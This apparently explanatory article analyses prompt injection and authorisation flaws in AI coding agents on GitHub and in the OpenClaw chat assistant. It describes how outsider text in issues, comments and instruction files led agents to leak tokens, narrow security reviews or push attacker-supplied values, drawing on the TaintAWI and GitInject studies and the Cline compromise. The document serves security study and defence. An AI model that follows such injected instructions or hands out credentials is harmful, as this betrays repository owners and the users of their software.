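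De La Brosse also suggested keeping the privileged trigger and adding a test that the branch belongs to the project's own repository. Only people and programs with write access can create a branch there, so a branch from the contributor's fork would fail the test. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, GitHub has since given the standard step for fetching code a safer default for pull requests, which applies unless a workflow explicitly overrides it. Projects that follow a supported major version of that step got the change automatically, but those that fixed an exact version, often as a security measure, have to update the version themselves.

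### Permission from one event, a cut-off from another

A workflow can correctly identify a person and check their permission, yet still pass material they never saw to a privileged run. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes such a flaw, which the security company CodeAnt AI reported to Anthropic in August 2026. It affected projects in which a maintainer starts Claude Code Action by labelling an issue.

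The flaw involves GitHub's triage role, which lets a collaborator manage labels and post comments but not change code. The action checked the permission of the account that applied the label, so a triage collaborator could not start a run by applying it. When a maintainer applied the label, the run started and could edit files, commit changes and push them to the repository.

The action also filtered the comments the agent would see. A run takes a little time to start and only then reads the issue, so somebody could add a comment after the maintainer had triggered the agent. The action therefore left out any comment posted or edited after the trigger time. Earlier in the year, RyotaK had reported a related problem in which an attacker could alter a trusted user's issue before the agent fetched it, and Anthropic had responded by ignoring later edits.

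For labels, however, the action took the trigger time from the issue's history instead of from the event that had started the run. It used the most recent time anyone had applied a label of the same name, without checking who had applied it. Someone else's later event could therefore set the cut-off for a run that the maintainer had authorised.

Jha's main test had a maintainer apply the label at 10:01 and a triage collaborator post a comment at 10:02. The researchers then varied what happened next:

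| Case | Cut-off used | Was the 10:02 comment included? |
|---|---|---|
| No further labelling | 10:01 | No |
| Collaborator applies a different label at 10:03 | 10:01 | No |
| Collaborator applies the same label at 10:03 | 10:03 | Yes |
| Same label again, but the action must match the account | 10:01 | No |

The collaborator's label at 10:03 could not start a run of its own, but it changed what the maintainer's run would read. Each case gave the same result in all three runs.

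In a second test, Jha checked whether the comment could affect the repository. The maintainer's issue asked the agent to copy a release-approval value from the discussion into a file, and the collaborator's comment supplied a value. The agent committed and pushed a file containing that value when the cut-off moved, but no file appeared when the cut-off stayed at 10:01. The test used a local stand-in for the model service, so it shows that the action's tools would carry out the write but does not measure how often a live model would do so.

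The comment contained no instruction. The agent was doing what the maintainer had asked, but with data it should not have been able to access, so this is an authorisation failure even if the model never obeys an outsider. OpenAI's *Security* gives a related warning about the company's own coding agent: a maintainer who labels an outsider's issue has approved the run, but the issue may still contain harmful input.

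Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 (high). An attacker would have needed a triage role, a workflow triggered by labels, a task in which the added data mattered, and good timing, because the second labelling had to happen before the run looked up the history. As of 24 August 2026, Anthropic had not confirmed a fixed version.

The action identified the event by its type, its label name and its being the newest, but several events can share those properties. Jha prefers to carry the original event's identifier through the whole run, or at least to keep the time and content that came with it. If the action must search the history, it should consider only events up to when GitHub delivered the original one, and stop if more than one fits. Matching the account would have blocked the attack in the table, but Jha doesn't consider it a complete repair because the same maintainer might apply a label twice.

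Anthropic has used the better pattern elsewhere. A commit message in *Claude Code Action* describes taking an issue's title from the original event instead of fetching it later, so the prompt contains the title as it was when the event occurred.

### Which remedies would have stopped which failures

Developers have proposed or adopted several remedies for these mistakes. The table applies each to the three cases: the unknown app that started Claude Code Action, the outsider's code that arrived in a Dependabot update, and the comment that got in after a maintainer had authorised a run.

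| Remedy | Unknown app | Outsider's code in a Dependabot update | Late comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a stable account number | Yes, against a list | No | No |
| Check the author of the change | Only against a list | Yes | Yes, if it covers comments |
| Require verified commits | No | Only if it covers every commit | No |
| Bind approval to exact content | If a person must approve | If a person must approve | Yes |
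| Refuse bots unless listed | Yes | No | No |
| GitHub's rule on workflow-token events | No | No | No |

Each GitHub account has a number that stays the same if the owner renames the account. Checking that number against a list would have kept out the unknown app, but so would checking the full name. Neither check helps with Dependabot updates. BoostSecurity includes the triggering actor's numeric identifier among the values that an attacker can confuse, because the number correctly identifies Dependabot, and Dependabot did cause the event.

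Claude Code Action now refuses all bots except those the maintainer names in the "allowed_bots" setting. This stops unknown apps, but the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Security* page warns that the action does not check a listed bot's permissions on the repository, and that the bot need not even be installed there. The setting also accepts an asterisk, which admits every bot. On a public repository whose workflow responds to new issues or comments, the asterisk restores the original vulnerability, because anyone's app can start the agent with its own prompt.

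OpenAI's equivalent has become stricter. In October 2025 the instructions for its *Codex GitHub Action*, which runs the company's coding agent, described an "allow-bots" setting that let apps and bot accounts skip the write-access check. It was off by default, but a maintainer who wanted to admit one bot had to admit them all. By September 2026 the setting covered only "github-actions[bot]", the account that workflows use when they act with their own tokens. Maintainers must name any other bot in a separate list, which does not accept an asterisk as a wildcard.

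Refusing the asterisk prevents a convenient mistake and gives up little, since a project rarely needs to admit bots that it cannot name. But a list only controls which bots may start the agent. Many projects would list Dependabot, which can still carry an outsider's code. In the labelling flaw, a maintainer's account started the run, so a list of bots did not apply.

The same limit applies to GitHub's central actor rules, which can block unknown apps but would let Dependabot through wherever the organisation has allowed it. GitHub's event rules are more useful against Dependabot updates because an organisation can use them to prohibit "pull_request_target" in all its repositories. Administrators can first run the rules in a trial mode that shows what they would block, which might have kept the kernel developers' workflow from breaking.

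Checking who opened the pull request kept Homebrew safe, and PyPI adopted the same check as its fix. For the unknown app, the check would have helped only if the action had compared the author with a list, because the app really had opened the issue.

An author check, however, identifies whoever opened the pull request, not whoever wrote the latest commit. BoostSecurity describes the author fields as probably safe for events other than an update. It does not explain the exception, but a likely reason is that someone with write access can add commits to a branch after Dependabot has opened a pull request from it. The outside contributor in the example repository could not do that, but a maintainer or someone with a stolen maintainer's token could.

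Similarly, Anthropic's action has a setting that passes on comments only from listed accounts. If the project in Jha's test had listed only its maintainers, the agent would not have seen the collaborator's comment, whatever the cut-off was. But it would also have missed useful comments from everyone else, and reading those is often why a project runs the agent.

Whoever makes a commit can set the author's name to anything, so BoostSecurity lists commit names and email addresses as forgeable. A cryptographic signature is much stronger evidence, because GitHub can verify which account's key produced it.

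In a Dependabot update from an outsider's fork, though, the newest commit may well be Dependabot's own, with the outsider's commits beneath it. A workflow that verified only the newest commit would accept the whole branch, so it has to verify every commit that the pull request would add. Signatures also would not have helped with the late comment. Claude Code Action can sign its commits, and the signature on a commit containing the collaborator's value would correctly show that the action made the commit.

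An approval can apply to a pull request in general or to one version of it. GitHub gives an example of the general kind in the documentation for CodeQL, its code-analysis tool. A workflow runs an outsider's code only after a maintainer has added a "safe to test" label. But the workflow starts again whenever the outsider changes the pull request, and the label from the earlier review is still there. The workflow also fetches the code by branch name, so the outsider can replace the code after the maintainer adds the label but before the workflow fetches it.

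Such gaps can be long enough to exploit. Before GitHub withdrew Dependabot's merge command in January 2026, BoostSecurity observed merges that happened 20 seconds or more after somebody had asked Dependabot for them. The remedy is for the approval to name a commit by its identifier. Git computes the identifier from the commit's content and history, so any change produces a different one. For an issue, the equivalent is a saved copy of the text and comments as they were when the maintainer started the run.

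This would have stopped the late comment. In the other two cases, it would help only if a person had to give approval. Nobody had to approve the unknown app's issue, and automatic merging exists so that nobody has to approve Dependabot's changes. An exact record of what a workflow approved is little use if the workflow approved it because it misidentified the author.

**Events from a workflow's own token.** According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, events caused by a job's own token normally don't start another workflow, in order to prevent loops. The check that closed Anthropic's hole has the same stated purpose, but it depends on what kind of account caused the event, whereas GitHub's rule depends on which token did.

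Because of that difference, GitHub's rule would not have stopped any of the three failures. The unknown app used its own token, Dependabot's update came from Dependabot, and the triage collaborator was a person.

The rule does prevent a different escalation. Suppose the maintainer of the example repository adds a second workflow, which starts a code-writing agent whenever an issue receives the label "ready". The issue-sorting agent can add labels, so an outsider's text might lead it to add "ready". If the agent uses its job's token, the label appears but the second workflow does not start.

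The protection disappears if the maintainer gives the agent a different token. GitHub's documentation recommends an app token or a personal access token when one workflow should start another, and its example is a job that adds a label. If the agent added a label with the maintainer's personal token, the label would look like the maintainer's own action. This is impersonation, and it would pass a check that the triggering actor has write access.

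A rule against loops can also create risks. Until June 2026, pull requests opened by "github-actions[bot]" started no tests, so people could accidentally merge them untested. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced that the tests now wait for approval. GitHub's reason is that generated code should not automatically run workflows that may have access to sensitive information. Using a personal token or an app token also avoids this approval.

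### A safer test for the merge bot

The maintainer of the example repository can combine several of these remedies. The merge bot would skip human approval only if the pull request's author has the dependency-update bot's account number, the branch belongs to the repository itself, and every new commit has that bot's verified signature. Its merge command would name the commit that met these conditions, so the command would fail if the branch changed later. The bot would ignore the triggering actor, which gives no useful information about the change.

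This would sometimes block harmless changes. If the maintainer added a small correction to one of the bot's branches, the pull request would contain a commit without the bot's signature and would need an ordinary approval. That seems reasonable, because the exception was for changes that the bot had made alone.

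## How does text written by an outsider turn into a privileged command?

Even if every identity check in the example repository works, the issue-sorting agent still has to read what strangers write. When the outside contributor opens an issue, their text can lead to a privileged command in five steps:

1. GitHub correctly records the contributor as the triggering actor and starts the workflow.
2. The workflow copies the issue's title and body into the model's prompt, next to the maintainer's request to choose labels.
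3. The contributor has worded part of the issue as an instruction, and the model follows it.
4. The model calls a tool, for example to change a label or run a shell command, and the agent's software carries out the call.
5. The tool sends its command to GitHub with the job's token. The token is valid and covers the operation, so GitHub carries it out.

Because GitHub checks only the job's permissions, the contributor never needs to see the token, let alone steal it.

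How much the contributor can gain depends on what else the agent can reach. According to Microsoft (2026), the machine that runs a workflow may also hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to read these even if the job's token grants almost no permissions.

An older kind of attack looks similar but doesn't need a language model. In October 2026 Babo and Nakibly, of the security company Radware, reported a campaign against public GitHub repositories. Someone had hidden shell commands in at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments across 61 repositories, posting most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September (Owen, 2026, *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*). Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but could not say whether they altered any code.

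Those commands could run only where a workflow pasted an outsider's text directly into shell code. Programmers call this script injection, and they can prevent it by passing the text to the script as a variable, which the shell treats as data. Prompts have no equally firm boundary between data and instructions, because the agent has to understand all the text in an issue, including any instructions it contains.

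### Two routes to a command

Wang and colleagues distinguish two routes. In the first, *prompt-to-agent*, the outsider's text steers an agent with tools, and the agent itself performs the privileged operation. In the second, *prompt-to-script*, the text shapes the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. The labelling workflow in the Codex repository, the earlier example from their study, was open to both.

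The script route is easy to overlook because the model may have no tools or permissions. Wang and colleagues found a case in an example workflow that Google published for its Gemini agent. The model read a batch of issues and returned issue numbers with labels for each, and a script applied the labels. The script checked that the labels were on an approved list but not that the issue numbers belonged to the batch, so text in one issue could change the labels on a different issue or pull request.

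As with Hardy's compiler, the outsider could influence the target's name while the script supplied the permission. More than 100 workflows had adopted Google's example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after the researchers reported the problem.

GitHub's official template for summarising new issues had a more serious version of the problem. It pasted the model's summary into a shell command, so the shell could run part of the summary as code. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026, but projects that had already copied it kept the old version. The researchers' scan found 93 such projects.

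### How the analyser traces an outsider's text

Wang and colleagues built a program called TaintAWI to find both routes. It uses *taint analysis*, which marks data that an outsider can control and follows the mark through a program. It reads workflow files without running them and applies these rules:

1. Mark every part of the event that an outsider can write, such as an issue's body, a comment or a branch name.
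2. If marked data flows into another value, mark that value too.
3. If marked data reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, report a prompt-to-agent flaw.
4. If marked data reaches the prompt of any model, mark everything the model produces.
5. If a marked answer reaches a script or command that can change something, report a prompt-to-script flaw.

Under Rule 4, TaintAWI cautiously assumes that the outsider influenced a model's whole answer, because nobody can reliably work out which words in it came from which part of the prompt. When the researchers switched this rule off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 flaws they had confirmed, and none on the script route.

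TaintAWI then discards any path that an effective guard blocks. A guard is effective only if it prevents an outsider from starting the model. It can be a setting in the *action* (the ready-made component that a workflow calls), such as a list of permitted users, or a condition in the workflow file, such as a requirement that the issue's author be a collaborator. A list that admits everyone does not count. Neither does a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions, because the model reads that sentence together with the attack.

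The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It found a potentially exploitable path in 881 workflows, of which 362 had effective guards, and reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed every report by hand, confirmed 496 as exploitable and rejected 23, a precision of 95.6%. "Exploitable" here means that an outsider could start the run and had a path to a privileged operation. These results do not measure how often a model would follow the outsider's text.

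Issue titles and bodies were a source of the outsider's text in 429 of the confirmed cases. The script route appeared in 419 cases and the agent route in 103, including 26 cases open to both. The outsider could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label, a comment or an edit, in 391 cases, and 307 cases involved shell commands or other tools. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer, accounted for 393 cases. The model in those cases had no tools, so removing an agent's tools would not have helped.

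### Who may start the model

The researchers also examined 1,033 actions advertised as AI-assisted, and only 21 had an explicit check on who was calling them. Of the 1,033, 301 turned out not to use a language model, but even if all 21 are among the other 732, fewer than 3% of those have a check. A language model classified the actions, and its labels matched the researchers' on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions.

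Among the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action had caller checks. Claude Code Action appeared in 5,212 of the workflows and accounted for only 13 confirmed cases, a rate of about 0.25%. The ai-inference action, which has no such check, appeared in 795 workflows and accounted for 393 cases, a rate of 49%.

The caller check probably explains only part of that gap. Many projects also copied the same flawed template for ai-inference, and TaintAWI follows text that the workflow file passes to the model, whereas Claude Code Action can fetch an issue itself. Still, a check that is on by default protects projects whose maintainers never thought about checking callers. Of the 362 guarded workflows, 335 relied at least partly on the action's own check, and only 56 had an effective condition of their own.

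Fewer than 362 workflows may actually be protected. The study counts a workflow as protected if it has a guard such as a check on the sender's name or a label that trusted people apply, but the Dependabot updates and Jha's late comment got past guards of these kinds.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving the model only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the outsider's words out of the maintainer's request and may help the model tell the two apart. But the model still reads those words, so the agent's later actions still need to be limited. Their advice to check the model's answer against a strict list offers stronger protection, but only if the check also covers the target, as Google's script showed.

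Of the 496 confirmed flaws, other people had already reported 153, which remained unfixed. The researchers prioritised 187 of the 343 new ones, in repositories that seemed to be in use. For 102 of these, they found no private way to report a flaw, so they asked the maintainers to provide one. They formally reported the other 85. Maintainers responded in 26 cases and accepted or fixed 24. OpenAI and Google acknowledged the other two.

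TaintAWI also misses some flaws. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only other tools had raised and found 13 real flaws among them. TaintAWI can fail to follow text through complicated scripts, and it lacks information about the inputs and outputs of some new actions. The four other tools covered at most 78 of the 496 confirmed flaws, but that comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 came from its own reports.

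### What happens when the attacks run on GitHub

A path in a workflow file shows that an attack is possible, but whether it works also depends on the model and the machine. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested this with real workflows. Their software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, submits an attack and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then checks what happened on GitHub, such as whether a token appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. For attacks that succeed when a code review misses something, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked its verdict.

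The researchers tried eleven attacks against agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding tool. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 worked against at least one model. Each provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. They ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs always had the same result.

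The attacks arrived in two ways. Some were in the description of a pull request or the body of an issue. Others were in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which coding agents load to learn a project's rules. This table counts the attacks that succeeded, leaving out those that only ran up the project's bill and two tests on Cline's workflow:

| Model | From a description or issue | From an instruction file |
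|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted all the instructions planted in descriptions and issues, but seven followed the instruction files. To review a pull request, the workflow fetches the proposed version of the code, including any instruction file the outsider added. The agent's software then loads that file as if the project's owner had written it, although nobody has merged it. The software identifies the file by its name, when it should check which branch the file came from. Claude Code Action had a similar flaw when it accepted any account whose name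 ended in "[bot]".

Some of the instruction files made the agent post a token in a public comment, and others changed its judgement. In one test, the file narrowed the scope of a security review, and Claude missed a planted flaw that it had reported without the file. This attack did not require the agent to use a shell or expose a credential. On the example repository, such an attack would become an authorisation failure if the merge bot accepted the agent's review as an approval.

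Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Isbarov and colleagues also note that a model can refuse an instruction in a description, but the software around it controls whether a file is presented as the owner's. Once the software presents an outsider's file that way, the model cannot distinguish it from a real one.

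The researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The instruction-file versions worked every time on both. On Hugging Face, stealing a token through the pull request's description also worked in all five runs. The same text had failed on GitHub and GitLab, so an attack's outcome can depend on the workflow.

### Which settings decided whether a credential was within reach

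The first setting controls whether the step that fetches a project's code leaves the job's token on the machine. By default the token stays there so that later steps can use it. In OpenAI's workflow, the agent could read the stored token, and text in a pull request's description led GPT-4o mini to reveal it. One line of configuration stops the step from leaving the token behind.

The choice of trigger also matters. The Gemini workflow could expose the key through which the project is billed for Gemini, but only because the researchers had replaced the "pull_request" trigger in Google's published example with the riskier "pull_request_target". The result therefore applies to projects that use "pull_request_target", which Google documents with a warning.

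The agent's permitted commands decided whether it could get at a credential on the machine. Isbarov and colleagues tested these settings and several others against nine attacks that arrive by pull request, along with five ordinary reviewing tasks:

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not leave the job's token on the machine | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
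| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three changes above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Leaving no token behind is the obvious first step, since it had no drawbacks in these tests. It did not protect the Gemini key, which the agent's own program held in memory. Restricting the tools protected the key in the tests but had no effect on the four attacks that targeted the agent's judgement. Removing Markdown files helped against those attacks because the instruction files were in that format, though some agents also load instructions from other file types.

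Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack in the set, because it reviewed no changes from outsiders. For a project that wants those changes reviewed, the three cheaper measures together are a better start. They failed to stop two attacks: one on the agent's judgement and one that ran up costs, in which a single very long pull request could cost the owner $1.11.

A simulation can easily miss these details. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with AgentDojo, a widely used test that simulates an agent's tools. Of the 14 cases in which an attack worked on GitHub, AgentDojo classified ten as safe, because its simulated machine had no stored token to steal. It also predicted success in eight of the 55 cases that failed on GitHub.

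An attack's success also depends on which account submits it. In one trial, researchers submitted a malicious pull request from the owner's account, and in all five runs it led an agent to move a release tag, which marks the code that users receive. When they submitted it from an outsider's fork, GitHub never started the job.

### The Cline incident

In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, and the company traced the compromise to an AI agent that sorted GitHub issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the maintainers had added the agent on 21 December 2025. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. Earlier that December, the security company Aikido had warned about workflows of this kind, in a warning covered by CyberScoop.

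The issue-sorting job's token could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change code. However, workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache, which stores files so they don't have to be downloaded again. Cline's nightly release workflow used files from this cache and held the credentials for publishing new versions. Someone who could run commands in the issue-sorting job could plant a file in the cache, and the release workflow would run it.

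In an access matrix, the issue-sorting job would have had no permission to publish. But it could write to something that the release job read and trusted, which amounted to the same power. Cline had limited the token without limiting the agent's influence on other jobs. Adnan Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, points out in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials were also more powerful than their name suggests, because the sites that distribute Cline's software accepted them for ordinary releases too.

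Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. It removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The exposed token stayed active, and the page Cline used to check its work did not list it. The next day an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token.

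On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, without users' consent. The release was available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* by the security company StepSecurity. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no sign that anyone had taken user data, but whoever held the token could have published malicious code.

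Khan could not establish that the attacker got in through the issue-sorting agent, though he considers it the most obvious path. He found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. The February release would not have happened without the later failure to revoke the token, which had nothing to do with AI.

Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm with short-lived credentials tied to a particular workflow run. It concluded that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

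That equivalence holds only if the model follows the text. Claude Opus 4.5 did so every time in Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, but the three Claude models in GitInject refused every attempt to steal a credential through an issue or description. Opus 4.5 was not one of those three, which may explain the difference, but the wording may also matter. In Khan's text, the request appeared as a routine setup step, whereas the GitInject attacks were more open requests for secrets.

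### Why a low success rate is not a permission check

In GitInject, an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, according to the 95% interval that Isbarov and colleagues report. By the same method, an attack would have to fail about 380 times in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

A rate of 1% would still be too high for many purposes, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

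1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. If a better model cut p to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10%, and the attacker would need roughly 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

An attacker can make a hundred attempts quickly. The campaign that Radware described produced most of its 83 posts in under an hour. Datadog reported another campaign in which an account that claimed to be an AI agent opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments in four days. Both campaigns spread their attempts over many repositories, which suits an attacker who doesn't mind which project is compromised.

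However, real attempts are not fully independent. In GitInject, the same text always had the same result on GitHub. GitInject also tested ten rewordings of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every version in a pull request's description still failed. Repeating an attack may therefore achieve less than the formula suggests.

An attacker can learn from failed attempts in private. Many workflow files are public, so GitInject can often reconstruct the prompt and test an attack directly on the model. Each trial takes less than five seconds, compared with one or two minutes on GitHub. A maintainer reading the project's history might see only the final attempt.

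A permission check doesn't weaken in this way. If a contributor lacks permission to merge, GitHub will reject their thousandth merge command just as it rejected the first. The acceptable injection rate therefore depends on what one successful injection would allow. An agent that can only add labels might occasionally mislabel an issue, which the maintainer can correct. If the agent can run commands on a machine that holds a publishing token, one success can be enough for an attacker to take over the project's releases.

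## Whose instructions should an AI agent obey?

In the simplest case, an AI agent should obey its owner, and everyone else should get only what the owner allows. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines the owner as the person who sets up the agent, administers it and can change or revoke its permissions. But an agent on a chat app receives requests from its owner, colleagues, strangers and other agents in the same place and in the same plain language. Strangers can therefore give it instructions directly, without hiding them in a bug report.

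Two checks can stop unauthorised instructions. The first is ordinary code that compares the sender's account with a list, then either delivers the message to the model or drops it. The second is the model's judgement about who is speaking and what that person may ask for.

### OpenClaw's lists

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack. A program called the gateway passes their messages to a language model, which can run shell commands, read and write files, and send messages. OpenClaw's security guidance recommends "access control before intelligence": the owner should first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it may act, and should assume that somebody will manipulate the model.

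The gateway keeps separate lists for three questions:

- **Who may talk to the agent?** Each chat app has its own list. By default, a stranger who sends a direct message gets a pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the code.
- **Who may use slash commands?** These are typed instructions, such as "/restart", that the gateway handles itself. If the owner leaves this list unset, the gateway falls back on the lists of who may talk.
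- **Who is an owner?** Only owners may change settings with "/config", override them temporarily with "/debug" or install plugins, according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes the owner list as separate from the list for ordinary commands, but the software has not always kept the two separate. Some people let anyone talk to their agent by entering an asterisk in the list of allowed senders. Before version 2026.4.21, if they had not named an owner and their chat app's plugin reserved some commands for owners, the gateway used the list of allowed senders to decide who the owner was. As a result, the gateway treated every sender as an owner.

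A stranger could then use "/config", "/debug" or "/send" on that app. GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026) notes that the flaw did not by itself give access to owner-only tools or the host machine, and rates it 4.3 out of 10. In the OSV vulnerability database, *CVE-2026-44991* (2026) rates it only 2.3 under a newer version of the scoring system. The code checked whether the sender was allowed to talk, when it should have checked whether the sender was the owner. With no owner on the list, the safe choice would have been to refuse all owner commands from chat.

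In a second leak, an asterisk set for one channel in the owner list could also apply to commands from web chat and from inside the gateway, so a sender could act as an owner where the asterisk was not meant to apply. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.25. OSV's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026) rates the flaw 6.0. GitLab's collection of OpenClaw advisories includes two earlier leaks of the same kind. On iMessage, approval to send direct messages could also satisfy the check for a restricted group. On Slack, when anyone could send direct messages, the gateway treated anyone who sent one as authorised to give commands.

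Other flaws lay in how the gateway identified senders when checking them against the list. On Telegram, it could match a sender by username, which people can change or give up, so a stranger could get in by taking a permitted user's old name. The remedy is to match the permanent account number instead. For several other apps, OpenClaw now allows name matching only through a setting called "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching".

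However, authorising a number gives no protection if anyone can forge a message that contains it. When Telegram delivered messages to a web address and the owner had not set a shared secret, the gateway authorised the number without authenticating the message, so it could accept a forged message with the owner's number.

The worst-rated of these flaws let people edit the lists, which, as in Lampson's matrix, gives more power than any entry on them. Before version 2026.3.24, a program with permission to send messages through the gateway could use the "/allowlist" command to change who was authorised, because the gateway did not recheck the program's permissions when the command arrived internally. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1.

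The "/approve" command had a related problem. OpenClaw can hold a shell command until someone approves it, and the gateway rejected direct approvals from programs that lacked the permission. But such a program could send "/approve" in a chat message instead, and the gateway would execute it through an internal connection with more privileges. The gateway was therefore a confused deputy, and the flaw did not depend on a model making a mistake.

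### A shared agent has one set of permissions

None of these lists gives different people different permissions over the agent's tools. According to OpenClaw's guidance, if several people can message one agent that has tools, "each of them can steer that same permission set". The gateway can keep their conversations apart, which protects privacy, but a shell command runs with the same permissions whoever requests it.

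Under this rule, a bot's own permissions apply no matter who asks. Suppose two colleagues share an agent, but only one of them may read the salary files. If the agent can read them, the other colleague can ask it for them in plain words. OpenClaw's owner list won't prevent this, because the request isn't a slash command. By default, OpenClaw also lets the agent run shell commands on its host without approval.

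OpenClaw's developers regard this as the intended design for a personal assistant. They accept a shared agent for a company team whose members trust one another, provided it runs on a dedicated machine and handles only business. For people who don't trust one another, they recommend separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally under separate operating-system accounts. They usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the injection gets past a documented boundary, and OpenClaw's *Trust model* lists "Prompt injection alone proves auth bypass" as a common misreading.

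That is a reasonable way to define a product's limits, but it leaves a lot to the owner. Someone who adds an agent to a busy group chat may not realise that everyone on the list can, in effect, use the agent's permissions. People who are not on the list cannot start the agent, but they can still have some influence because the model receives quoted messages and earlier parts of the thread by default. A separate setting can filter these out.

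Some actions are too sensitive to leave to the model even when the owner asks for them. An agent with access to the gateway's settings could weaken its own restrictions, so the developers kept a list of settings it must not change. They maintained that list by hand, and it fell behind as they added settings. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced it with a short list of settings the agent may change, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*. The agent now can't change a new setting unless a developer adds it to the list.

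### Messages from other bots

OpenClaw ranks other bots no lower than people. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, the gateway accepts bots' messages by default on Discord, Slack and Mattermost, subject to the usual rules about who may talk and whether they must mention the agent. Agent owners can switch bot messages off on these three apps. On Telegram, a bot goes through the same sender checks as a person.

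The gateway has a rate limit specifically for bots. If two bots exchange more than 20 messages in a minute, the gateway ignores the pair for the next minute. This stops runaway exchanges, but a single harmful request from a permitted bot gets through as easily as one from a permitted person.

It would probably not have stopped a slower loop that Shapira and colleagues set up. They told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and the agents were still doing so after at least nine days. By then they had used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write), an average of fewer than five a minute. The person who started the exchange owned neither agent, but the owner bore the cost.

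Agents can also send messages to each other within one gateway. GitLab's collection includes a flaw in which OpenClaw stored these messages as if the user had typed them, without recording where they came from. The model then had no way to tell another agent's request from its user's.

### What developers tell their models about authority

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat such messages when the software does label them. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's own rules above those of the developer who builds an application, and the developer's above the user's. Since the February 2025 version, tool results, attached files and quoted text have had no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. A reply from another agent that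 arrives as a tool result therefore has no authority of its own.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, reaches much the same result through roles. It uses "principal" more narrowly than access-control writers do, to mean the parties whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information. For example, if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on what the user wants.

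Under the constitution, another AI agent can be an operator or a user, because that status depends on its role, not on what kind of entity it is. When one copy of Claude gives tasks to other copies, it is their operator or user, and what they send back to it is information rather than instructions. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, this is "B quoting A", where B is the relaying agent and A is the reported approver.

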